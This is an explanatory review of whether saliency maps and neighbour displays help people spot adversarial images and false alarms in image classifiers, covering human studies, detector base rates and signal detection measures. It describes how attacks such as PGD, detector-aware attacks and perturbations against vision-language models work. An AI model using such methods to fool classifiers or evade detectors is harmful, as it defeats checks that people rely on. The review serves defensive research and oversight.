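# Do visual explanations help practitioners recognise adversarial examples and false alarms in image classifiers?

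## What would a person have to recognise?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "truck" or "baseball player". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled photographs and give each answer with a confidence score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a classifier give a wrong output. In a typical pair from *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025), the classifier labelled the original photograph "baseball player" with 67% confidence and the altered version "iPod" with a confidence that rounds to 100%.

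In symbols, the attacker adds a change δ to the original image x:

x′ = x + δ, where |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

The limit ε, called the perturbation budget, is the most the attack may change any pixel value. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so researchers often write the budget as a fraction of 255. At ε = 8/255, no pixel value changes by more than 8 steps. Some studies limit the total size of the change instead. An attacker with access to the network's internals can calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the classifier's error. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in that direction, cuts any change larger than ε back to ε, and repeats. Many tests of defences use this procedure, which is called projected gradient descent (PGD).

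An attack detector is a program that flags inputs it judges to be adversarial. Detectors make mistakes, so an operator may want a person to check some of the images, and may give that person a visual explanation of the classifier's answer. One common form is the saliency map, a heat map that estimates which regions of the image influenced the output. Another is the nearest-neighbour display, which shows the training images that the model represents as most similar to the new one. Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues automated the use of neighbours in *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* (2021). They trained a network to recognise attacks from the known clean and attacked images that lie closest to a new image in the classifier's internal representation. A practitioner, meaning someone who builds, operates or relies on image classifiers at work, would have to interpret a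 display of neighbours by eye.

### Two layers of error

A baggage-screening system might use a classifier that raises an alarm when it detects a weapon in a scan, along with a separate attack detector. Either program can be wrong while the other is right.

| Outcome | Classifier that reports weapons | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|
| True alarm | Weapon in the bag, alarm | Altered image, alarm |
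| Missed case (false negative) | Weapon in the bag, no alarm | Altered image, no alarm |
| False alarm (false positive) | No weapon, alarm | Unaltered image, alarm |
| Correct all-clear | No weapon, no alarm | Unaltered image, no alarm |

An attack can cause either of the classifier's errors, missing a gun or classifying an umbrella as one. If the attack fails, the classifier gives the right answer, but the detector should still flag the image because it has been altered. Classifiers also make errors without an attack. Some unaltered photographs, which researchers call natural adversarial images, tend to produce wrong answers from many classifiers. An attack detector is correct not to flag such a photograph, even though the classifier's answer is wrong.

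A reviewer could therefore face different tasks. Seeing that the class is wrong is often easy for anyone who knows the classes, because the altered photograph of a baseball player still looks like a baseball player. It is much harder in a specialised field such as radiology, where the reviewer may be relying on the classifier because the right answer is not obvious. Seeing that someone has altered the image is harder still. When the budget is small, the change is nearly invisible, and the only clue may be the mismatch between picture and label, which an ordinary misclassification also produces. A user study with misclassified but unaltered images can therefore show whether people notice errors, but not whether they can tell an attack from an ordinary error.

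### Ten thousand images

How useful an alarm is depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all images that are attacked (or misclassified, in a study of ordinary errors). Suppose a detector checks 10,000 images, of which attackers have altered 1%. It flags 90% of the altered images and 5% of the clean ones.

| | Detector raises an alarm | Detector raises no alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images | 90 | 10 | 100 |
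| Clean images | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are caused by attacks. A person reviewing the alarms will see more than five harmless images for every attack, and will not see the 10 attacks that raised no alarm.

These rates are realistic. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector that caught 92.85% of PGD attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The 1% base rate is an assumption, and published tests often use a very different one. For instance, the test set in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) contains equal numbers of clean and attacked images. On such a mixture, the detector in the example would raise 4,500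 true alarms and 250 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms would be real. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, does not carry over from a balanced test to a setting where attacks are rare, even when the detector is the same.

### How good automatic detectors are now

The best recent figures are far better than those in the example. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) combines three scoring networks with a separate check that can overrule an alarm. Wan and Yang tested the system on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, as the classifier. At ε = 3/255, their detector caught 99.97% of the PGD attacks that had fooled the classifier and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 clean images. At those rates, the 10,000-image example would have about three false alarms and almost no missed attacks. If attacks were rarer, at one image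 in 10,000, only about 27% of this detector's alarms would be real.

Other detectors did much worse in the same comparison. Wan and Yang compared seven with their own, and five of them, including two simple controls that the researchers had built themselves, caught fewer than a quarter of the attacks. This is partly because a detector typically gives each image a score and flags those above a threshold. If a clean image scores higher than an attacked one, any threshold high enough to avoid a false alarm on the clean image also misses the attacked one.

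A threshold set on one kind of image can also fail on another. Wan and Yang set each detector's threshold on ImageNet photographs, aiming for a false alarm rate of 0.5%, and then ran the detectors on 2,000 clean satellite images. Three of the detectors each flagged between 33% and 57% of the satellite images, while VoteAlign flagged none.

All of these attacks targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for a change that fools both, and detectors have a poor record against such attacks. Abusnaina and colleagues noted in 2021 that a well-known optimisation attack could circumvent most earlier detectors. In *Learning to Verify* (2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained a second network to withstand such attackers. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught roughly 39% to 47% of attacks that limited how much each pixel could change, while the older methods they tested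 caught almost none. Rojas also found that an attack that took the detector into account got past every detector tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with a very high success rate.

Small changes can be hard to detect even when the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, PGD cut the accuracy of Rojas's classifier from 68.5% to zero, and Rojas's detector separated those images from clean ones barely better than chance. Detectors that catch most attacks may also raise many false alarms. The detectors in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) caught at least 98.8% of attacks on ImageNet, but the paper reports only that the false-alarm rate stayed under 55% at a budget of 1.0, measured by total change.

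The work left for a human reviewer therefore depends on whether the attacker has planned for the detector. If the attacker ignores a strong detector, the reviewer may have little to do beyond clearing a few false alarms. If the attacker has planned for it, more than half of the attacks may raise no alarm, and finding them is the reviewer's larger task.

### Why catching more attacks is not enough

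Suppose viewers in a study catch 70% of attacked images without a saliency map and 80% with one. These figures are hit rates, the share of attacked or wrongly classified images that a person identifies as such. The ten-point rise alone does not show that the map helps, because a viewer who calls every image attacked has a hit rate of 100% without recognising anything. Interpreting the rise also requires the false-alarm rate, which is how often the same viewers call a clean image attacked. Suppose that rate rose from 40% without the map to 52% with it.

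Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for decisions on uncertain evidence, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The theory assumes that every image seems suspect to the viewer to some degree. Attacked images seem more suspect on average than unattacked ones, but the two groups overlap, and the viewer says "attacked" whenever the impression passes a personal cut-off. In the simplest version, where both groups have the same spread, d′ is the distance between their averages. A d′ of 0 means the viewer cannot tell the two groups apart.

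A companion measure, the criterion c, is minus half the sum of the same two z values. It locates the cut-off, and a lower value means a viewer who is readier to say "attacked". For the invented study the results are:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without saliency map | 70% | 40% | 0.52 − (−0.25) = 0.78 | −0.14 |
| With saliency map | 80% | 52% | 0.84 − 0.05 = 0.79 | −0.45 |

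Sensitivity (d′) has stayed near 0.8, so the map has made viewers more suspicious but no better at telling the images apart. An operator might still welcome that if a missed attack does far more harm than an unnecessary check, but telling viewers to be more careful might have had the same effect without a map. If the map had instead left the hit rate at 70% and cut false alarms from 40% to 28%, d′ would have risen to about 1.1, but a study that showed people only attacked images would have missed the improvement.

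Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection to human oversight in general, with inaccurate and unfair outputs as the things to detect. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people work with AI, warns that a "test that scores only hits rewards suspicion". It also covers a practical problem for small user studies. A person who sees ten attacked images and catches all ten has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a hit to the count and one to the number of images, which gives 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. With so few images per person, d′ is a rough estimate, so it is better to estimate it across several sets.

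Experiments on a related problem, detecting AI-generated images, show that the distinction between better discrimination and greater suspicion is real. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 32 US government intelligence analysts could tell real photographs from AI-generated images, none of which were adversarial examples. After a 30-minute training session, the analysts' d′ rose by 0.36, while their criterion shifted only slightly towards "AI-generated", by an amount that chance could explain. In an earlier training experiment that the paper describes, people became nearly 20 percentage points better at identifying generated faces but 5 points worse at recognising real ones. Some of that gain may therefore have come from greater suspicion, which the hit rate alone would not have revealed.

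### With and without a warning

The analysts knew what to look for because the interface asked them about every image. Recognition is prompted when a person notices an attack or error after being warned that some may be present, or when asked about one. It is unprompted when there was no such warning or question, as when an inspector sorting photographs for another purpose remarks that a label makes no sense.

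A prompt may raise d′ because it gives people a reason to examine details they would otherwise skip, and it lowers the criterion because it makes suspicious answers seem welcome. Results from a prompted study therefore don't reliably show what people notice in routine work, especially if half of the test images were attacked and the participants could guess that.

Unprompted recognition is also harder to measure. Estimating d′ requires many judgements from each person on both attacked and clean images, but once researchers ask about a possible attack, that person's later judgements are no longer unprompted. Researchers can ask afterwards whether anything seemed odd, or count spontaneous remarks, but a participant who says nothing may have noticed something and not thought it worth mentioning.

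In the 10,000-image example, the alarm serves as a prompt for a reviewer who opens one of the 585 flagged images. The 10 missed attacks come with no alarm, so the reviewer can find them only by recognising them unprompted, unless they have had a general warning and check unflagged images too.

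## How often do people notice adversarial images with no explanation to help them?

A saliency map or a display of neighbouring images is useful only if people do better with it than without it. Several groups of researchers have measured how well people recognise adversarial images without either aid. They asked participants about every image, so their results measure recognition when prompted. Participants generally did not see the classifier's answer, so they had to spot the alteration without using a mismatch between picture and label as a clue.

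### Small changes to every pixel

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 paid participants online through Prolific. They first saw a clean image next to one altered at ε = 8/255, and then a clean image next to one altered at only 1/255, to show that some changes would be hard to see. They then judged whether each of 50 bird images was perturbed. The images were ten photographs in five versions each, one clean and four attacked at ε = 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

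People almost always missed the changes at 1/255. They identified most of the altered images from 4/255 upwards, and more than 80% at 8/255.

Classifiers fail at much smaller changes than people notice. On the same collection of birds, an attack at 1/255 cut the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used network, from 74% to 0.15%, so an attacker doesn't need to make a visible change to fool it. Adversarial training, which includes attacked images among the training examples, makes classifiers harder to fool. One ResNet-50 trained this way classified 53% of clean bird images correctly, 44% at 1/255 and 21% at 4/255. To fool it reliably, an attacker has to make changes large enough that people begin to notice them.

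The 80% figure is probably higher than a reviewer could expect at work. Four-fifths of the images were altered, so "perturbed" was usually the right answer. Participants also saw each bird five times and could compare the versions from memory.

Another test produced much lower rates. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) introduced M-Attack-V2, an attack on models that process both images and text. In its human study, people labelled 50 images as perturbed or clean, and half of the images were perturbed. They identified 42% of the attacked images at a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. Their accuracy on clean images was also lower at the smaller budget, so the lower detection rate was not simply due to more reluctance to say "perturbed".

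The same researchers compared four attacks, each with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Ten participants each chose the 20 most perturbed-looking images out of 40. They picked 84% of the images from an attack called AnyAttack but only about 30% of those from M-Attack-V2, so attacks with the same budget can differ greatly in how visible they are. These percentages rank the attacks but don't measure how often people notice an altered image. All 40 images were altered, although the researchers had told participants that half were, and choosing 20 of them meant the average had to be near 50% whatever people saw.

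### With and without the original

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested how much it helps to have something to compare an image with. They collected 1,526 questionnaires from senior and graduate computer science students at three institutions, whom they considered closer to system administrators than the general public is. They had first tried paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, but their answers were almost random, even for pairs of identical images.

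Each questionnaire contained 20 images or pairs, drawn from six standard collections. The researchers used 20 attacks, half of which produced ordinary adversarial examples, with a default perturbation budget of 8/255 where the attack needed one. The rest were backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with the classifier or its training data so that a certain mark or pattern triggers a wrong answer.

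Some students saw each altered image next to its original and said whether the two looked identical. Others saw three clean images from the same collection and then marked new images as benign or suspicious. The rest had no reference images.

| Available for comparison | Altered images caught | Clean images wrongly flagged | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original, side by side | 75.9% | 5.2% | 2.3 |
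| Three other clean images | 62.2% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% | 1.2 |

The d′ values are rough estimates from applying the formula to the averages in the table. The side-by-side value is for a slightly different task, in which students compared two pictures.

Students with no reference caught more attacks than students with three clean examples. Liu and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that adversarial images easily escape people who don't know the image collection. But the students without references were more suspicious in general, flagging almost twice as many clean images, and their lower d′ means they were somewhat worse at telling adversarial images from clean ones.

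The type of attack mattered at least as much as the reference image. Students caught 62% of the noise-based adversarial examples when they had the original and 49% when they had other clean images. Even with the original, they caught only 23% of the images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that will fool the classifier. When the attack pasted a patch onto part of the image, they caught about 90% on average in every condition.

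Detection rates varied most for an Instagram-style colour filter. Students spotted it 98.6% of the time when they saw the original image next to it, but only 33% to 39% of the time when they didn't. The filter changes the whole picture heavily, but the result looks like any other filtered photograph.

All of these judgements were quick. Students who had three clean examples took a median of 66 seconds for 20 images, or about three seconds per image.

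### Attacks with no pixel limit

An attacker can also recolour a wall or redraw a background, which may change pixel values far more than the usual limits allow. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) introduces a standard procedure for testing whether people notice such changes and applies it to six attacks. Three alter colours, and three redraw the image with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators.

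The researchers invited 599 people through Prolific and kept complete results from 346. Participants had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. The main task included six attention checks, such as heavily distorted pictures and images with written instructions on them. The results therefore apply to attentive people who could already recognise crude edits, and an unscreened group might do worse.

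Each participant rated 50 real and 50 attacked images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The researchers called an attack imperceptible only if an equivalence test showed that the average ratings of real and attacked images differed by no more than 0.2 points. An ordinary significance test couldn't show that the ratings were alike, because a small study may miss a real difference.

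| Attack | Method | Average rating, attacked images | Average rating, real images | Success against the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Redraws | −0.52 | 0.59 | 8% |
| SemanticAdv | Recolours | −1.06 | 0.92 | 14% |
| ACA | Redraws | −1.16 | 0.72 | 43% |
| DiffAttack | Redraws | −1.39 | 1.00 | 45% |
| cAdv | Recolours | −1.67 | 0.92 | 31% |
| NCF | Recolours | −1.69 | 1.03 | 92% |

All six attacks failed the test by a wide margin. AdvPP came closest to passing, but it fooled the classifier on only 8% of the images. NCF fooled it on 92%, but often with colours so unnatural that people easily noticed the changes.

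The more convincing attacks also made people doubt real photographs. In the AdvPP and ACA experiments, real images received lower ratings than in the other four experiments, and participants took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 in the others. Fazlija and colleagues gave the same rating task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. It rated between 89% and 95% of the recoloured images as modified, but only 29% of the AdvPP images, even though people on average found those suspicious.

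These attacks may have been easier to see because the target classifier had undergone adversarial training, so they may have needed larger changes than they would against an ordinary classifier. In a small test in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight participants accepted 57% of DiffAttack images as original, compared with 91.5% of clean images. They accepted only 11.5% and 19.2% of the images from two attacks that change pixels directly. With so few people, the researchers treated the results as only a rough indication.

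### Radiologists and altered mammograms

Most attacks leave the subject of a picture recognisable, but Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, studied attacks that change what the picture shows. They trained generative networks to insert cancerous-looking tissue into normal mammograms and to remove it from mammograms of patients with cancer. The altered versions fooled a diagnostic program on 69.1% of the images it had originally classified correctly. The program's wrong diagnosis then matches the altered picture, so a radiologist can't find the attack by comparing the two.

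Five breast imaging specialists, four attending radiologists and one fellow still in training, marked mammograms as real, not real or unsure. The researchers did not tell them how many were fake. After studying 100 images that they knew to be real, the readers judged another 100, which were also all real. They accepted between 53% and 92% of these as real. Two readers rejected 40% of the set, and the fellow doubted almost half of it.

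The readers judged 436 images, half of them altered. They then trained on 100 real images, each shown next to its altered version and a third image showing the difference. Nobody explained what to look for. After training, they judged 440 new images, again half of them altered.

| Reader (years in breast imaging) | Fakes caught, before → after training | Real images accepted, before → after | All images judged correctly, before → after |
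|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% | 61% → 58% |
| 2 (13) | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% | 58% → 57% |
| 3 (12) | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% | 67% → 75% |
| 4 (7) | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% | 82% → 82% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% | 53% → 46% |

Zhou and colleagues concluded that the training showed promise, and Readers 2 and 3 caught significantly more fakes afterwards. But Reader 2 also rejected many more real images, and that reader's d′ stayed near 0.4. Only Reader 3 judged more images correctly overall, and that improvement might have come from practice, since the study had no untrained comparison group. The researchers argued that extra false alarms may be acceptable in a clinic if they help to catch attacks, because checking a suspicious image is a small burden, but whether they are acceptable depends on how common attacks are.

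Neither more experience nor more time clearly helped. The best reader had seven years of experience, while the reader with the most experience caught the fewest fakes before training. Readers 2 and 5 spent the longest on the mixed sets and had the lowest overall accuracy. Five readers are too few to show how experience affects the task, but these results give no reason to assume that a specialist will notice an altered scan.

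### Guessing the machine's label

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports a result that sounds more encouraging, from eight experiments with 1,800 online participants. Five experiments used "fooling images", which are patterns of lines, blobs or coloured static that a classifier labels as familiar objects. The other three used altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and three-dimensional objects with altered surfaces.

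In all but one experiment, the researchers told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to these pictures and asked them to work out what those answers were. Participants choosing between the machine's label and a random one picked the machine's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In an experiment with 48 labels, 88% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

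Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much weaker agreement. With 48 images and 48 labels, random guessing would produce about one match with the machine, so two matches were enough to count as above chance. On average, participants matched the machine on only about 10% of the images, and nobody did so on half of them. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that the same scoring method would count 45% of blindfolded participants as agreeing with the machine.

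The researchers then tested whether people were choosing labels by ruling out poor alternatives. For ten of the fooling images, participants chose from four labels. When the three wrong labels were random, participants picked the machine's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels also suited the visible features, agreement fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected by chance. For example, the classifier had labelled an image containing a fluorescent orange curve a volcano, but "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" also fitted the curve. With new static-like images that the researchers had generated, agreement was no better than chance.

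Even the original 74% does not measure how often people detect attacks, because every picture had already fooled a classifier and there were no clean images on which to raise a false alarm. A participant could match a round golden blob to "bagel" without deciding whether anyone had tampered with the picture. Participants' success also depended heavily on the list of options. Zhou and Firestone thought it unlikely that people could easily name the machine's label without some idea of the options. They also doubted that people could see a gibbon in a well-known picture of a panda, which a classifier labelled "gibbon" after a faint change to every pixel.

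People can also respond to an alteration without recognising it. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that subtle adversarial changes can affect human judgements as well as a classifier's (*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*). They noted that a viewer might well dismiss such a change as a harmless imaging artefact.

Guessing the classifier's label could still help a reviewer who already suspects an attack. Zhou and Firestone pointed out that someone who sees odd marks on a speed-limit sign has only a few other numbers to consider.

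### What decides whether people notice

A larger change is usually easier to see, but its form and position also matter. *IAP* (2025) presents a patch attack that chooses where to place the change and limits how visible it is. The study showed pairs of clean and attacked images to 28 people with a machine-learning background, 82% of whom were familiar with adversarial examples. Even with this background and a clean copy for comparison, they correctly identified the attacked image in only 4.2% of the pairs, compared with 94.5% for another patch attack.

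Liu and colleagues found that noise was easier to see on plain backgrounds, such as a blue sky or a white wall, than in complex photographs. Students wrongly flagged fewer than 5.5% of clean ImageNet photographs in every condition. But with MNIST-M, a collection of digits on patterned backgrounds, they wrongly flagged 48.8% of clean images without references and 30.3% with three clean examples.

The original image is the most helpful reference in these studies, but a reviewer will rarely have it. Anyone with a trusted copy could have a computer compare the two files. Other clean images from the same source are easier to obtain, and in *Hide and Seek* they mainly reduced false alarms. A nearest-neighbour display also shows clean images for comparison, but it selects them by the classifier's own measure of similarity.

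Expertise helps only if it is relevant to how the image was altered. Knowing what adversarial noise looks like may help with a photograph, and knowing anatomy may help with a mammogram, but the readers' results show that years of clinical work do not automatically make someone good at finding fakes. No study described above gave specialists and lay participants the same images, so none measured the effect of expertise directly.

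Telling people to look for attacks can increase both correct detections and false alarms. If reviewers inspected all 10,000 images in the earlier example, where 1% are attacked, and performed like the students who had three clean references, they would catch about 62 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag about 1,230 clean images. About 5% of the images they flagged would be attacks. The automatic detector in that example caught 90 attacks and wrongly flagged 495 clean images.

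Unlike most of these participants, a reviewer at work would have the advantage of seeing the classifier's answer, which might clearly not match the picture. But the reviewer might have no reason to suspect an attack. Measuring the effect of not expecting one requires a direct comparison, such as one between warned and unwarned radiologists.

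## What do saliency maps and neighbouring images show when an image has been attacked?

A reviewer may be able to view a saliency map, a picture of what produced the classifier's answer. Whether the map could expose an attack depends on what it measures. Gradient maps, Grad-CAM and LIME are three widely used kinds, and each measures something different.

### Gradient maps

A classifier computes a score for every class and converts the scores into probabilities. A gradient map shows how sensitive one of those scores is to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated the score S of class c near an image I₀ with a linear function:

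S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

Each entry of w is the rate at which the score changes as one pixel value rises. A single backward pass from the score to the pixels computes all the entries. A colour pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and the map shows the largest absolute value among them. Bright pixels are those where a small change would move the score most.

A PGD attacker chooses each change using nearly the same calculation that produces a gradient map. But the map of the finished adversarial example marks where a further change would most affect the score, and the attacker may have made the existing changes elsewhere. If the score were linear, its gradient w would be the same for every image, so a photograph would have the same map before and after the attack. Real networks are not linear, so the maps do differ, but the differences don't necessarily show where the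 image was altered.

The general look of the map also depends on how the network learned. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) reports that ordinary networks give noisy, diffuse maps, while adversarially trained ones give sparser maps. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) offers a mathematical reason. If an attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, the largest increase in the classifier's error is approximately

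ε × Σᵢ |gᵢ|

where gᵢ is the gradient of the error at pixel i. Training against such attacks therefore penalises the sum of the absolute gradients, and a penalty of this form tends to push many of them towards zero. A speckled map may mean only that the classifier has had no adversarial training. To read anything into the speckle, a reviewer would have to know what the same classifier's maps look like on clean images.

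### Grad-CAM

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, works deeper inside the network. Convolutional networks turn an image into stacks of feature maps. Each map is a grid with high values wherever a certain pattern appears, such as fur or a wheel. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) used the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are complex but the grid still preserves their position.

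The program first calculates how much each feature map Aᵏ matters to class c. It takes the gradient of the class score yᶜ with respect to every cell of the feature map and averages over the Z cells:

αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results and replaces negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU:

Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ)

Suppose a layer has two feature maps, with weights of 2 and −1. A cell where their values are 3 and 1 gets 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and appears bright. A cell where their values are 0 and 4 gets −4, which is set to zero. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the finished grid had only 14 by 14 cells, which the program enlarged to cover the picture. Such a map can show a region but not a fine pattern of altered pixels.

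The saliency map of an attacked image depends on which class the user asks about. Selvaraju and colleagues attacked a photograph of a cat and a dog until the classifier called it an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probabilities of the correct labels, "boxer" and "tiger cat", fell almost to zero, yet the Grad-CAM maps for those two classes still located the dog and the cat. The researchers took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise. The result is less encouraging for someone trying to spot the attack, because these maps look just as they would on a clean photograph. The published illustration has no map for "airliner", the answer a reviewer would be checking.

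A map for the wrong class might still help distinguish attacks from ordinary errors. Selvaraju and colleagues also examined unaltered photographs that the classifier got wrong, and found that the maps often made the mistakes look reasonable. A map that highlights something resembling the wrong class would suggest an ordinary error, while one that highlights nothing relevant might suggest an attack. They did not test whether this difference is reliable.

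### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no access to the network's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, described a procedure that treats the classifier as a sealed box and tests how its answer changes when parts of the picture disappear:

1. A program divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels.
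2. It makes many copies of the image, greying out a random selection of patches in each.
3. The classifier gives each copy a probability for the class in question.
4. The program fits a linear formula that predicts this probability from which patches are present, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original.
5. It highlights the patches that raise the probability most.

In step 4, the program looks for patch weights w that make this sum small:

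Σ π(z) (f(z) − w·z′)²

Here z is a copy of the image, f(z) is the classifier's probability for that copy, z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which patches remain, and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues also limited the number of patches in the formula, to 10 in their image example.

When LIME greys out a patch, it removes the attacker's changes there along with the original content. If those changes produce the wrong label, greying out the patch should lower that label's probability, and LIME should give the patch a large weight. A reviewer is more interested in this than in the effect of a further tiny change. But if the attack relies on small changes across the whole image, no patch stands out, and the highlighted ones may look arbitrary.

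Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out a related limit, which is that the presence or absence of patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The same would apply to the recolouring attacks in *SCOOTER*, which change the whole picture. The explanation also depends on how the program divides the image into patches, a choice that *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines for images of documents.

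### Do the maps mark the altered region?

To test a saliency map, researchers need attacks whose location they know. In *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) used crops from 112 photographs they had taken themselves, so none could have been in the training data of the classifier, Inception v3. A program divided each picture into regions by colour. They then attacked up to ten of the largest regions, one at a time, changing only pixels inside the region and aiming for the label "wolf spider". This produced 608 adversarial examples, including a picture of flowers that the classifier labelled a wolf spider because of noise on a single blossom.

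The researchers compared LIME with a plain gradient map and with guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Each method marked the same number of pixels. They scored the overlap with the attacked region using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of pixels that are both marked and attacked by the number that are marked, attacked or both. If an attack covers 1,000 pixels and a map marks 1,000, half of them inside the attacked region, the index is 500/1,500, or 0.33.

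LIME had the best average rank (1.36, where 1 is best and 3 is worst), followed by guided backpropagation (2.06) and the plain gradient (2.58). All three marked a substantial part of the attacked region and clearly beat a random choice of pixels, but they also marked pixels outside that region. Göpfert and colleagues attributed this to the classifier's use of the whole image, since unaltered parts of a picture can also contribute to the label "wolf spider".

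The result looked weaker in a larger study. In *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*, Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022) argued that the earlier comparison may have favoured LIME because the attacks filled compact regions, which is also what LIME marks. They tested 13 methods on five ImageNet classifiers and averaged the pixel-level maps over the segments LIME used.

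In one experiment, researchers attacked whole images with PGD and used each method to pick the three most influential of about 11 segments per image. They then added the attacker's changes to the clean photograph in those three segments only. If the method had found the segments that caused the misclassification, these changes alone should have changed the label.

| Classifier | LIME | Guided backpropagation | Plain gradient |
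|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 68.5% | 60.2% | 57.8% |
| VGG16 | 55.4% | 49.4% | 40.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 44.7% | 36.2% | 27.1% |
| Inception v3 | 40.9% | 27.9% | 26.5% |
| DenseNet161 | 37.8% | 19.4% | 22.8% |

The percentages show how often the label changed. The maps do not explain all of the failures, because an attack that depends on changes across the whole image may stop working when most of them are removed, whichever segments remain. As a check, Hoedt and colleagues picked the segments where the attacker had made the largest changes, which requires both the original and the attacked image. For the main methods, the maps did roughly as well as this or slightly better. The shape of the segments made a large difference. When the researchers cut the images into 16 squares, LIME's rate on ResNet-50 fell from 44.7% to 17.5%.

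In another experiment, closer to a reviewer's task, Hoedt and colleagues kept the changes in only the one, three or five most altered segments and used the images that still fooled the classifier. They then had each method select the same number of segments. When only one segment contained changes, every method missed it in most cases. With three or five, the methods usually found between one and three, and rarely all of them. A random guess among 11 segments would find a single altered one about 9% of the time, so a map can beat chance and still miss it in most attacks. The researchers concluded that it is "questionable whether explanations are useful or potentially misleading".

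Differences in method help reconcile the two studies. Göpfert and colleagues gave credit for partial overlap, and their attacks concentrated all the necessary changes in one region. Hoedt and colleagues required explanations to identify the correct segment, and they used fragments of attacks designed for the whole image. Both studies found that LIME located the changes better than the gradient methods did on Inception v3.

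Maps did best when the attack consisted of a few distinct objects. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) studied classifiers that identify army vehicles in radar images. An attacker can fool these classifiers by attaching a few scatterers (objects that reflect radar differently) to the vehicle. Three scatterers cut the accuracy of the three networks tested from at least 97% to between 8% and 17%. People find radar images hard to read, so a reviewer may have little chance of noticing the scatterers without help.

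The system uses Bayesian neural networks, which have a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. It classifies an image several times with different sampled weights and raises an alarm if the answers differ too much. For a flagged image, it draws a guided backpropagation map for each sample, averages the maps and reduces the values of pixels that vary from sample to sample. It then highlights only the highest-scoring pixels.

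| Scatterers added | Covered by top 10 pixels | Covered by top 50 pixels | Covered by top 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7–73.6% | 81.3–90.7% | 88.7–94.4% |
| 2 | 33.5–50.5% | 63.9–77.9% | 77.3–86.3% |
| 3 | 23.5–36.3% | 54.9–67.0% | 68.9–79.6% |

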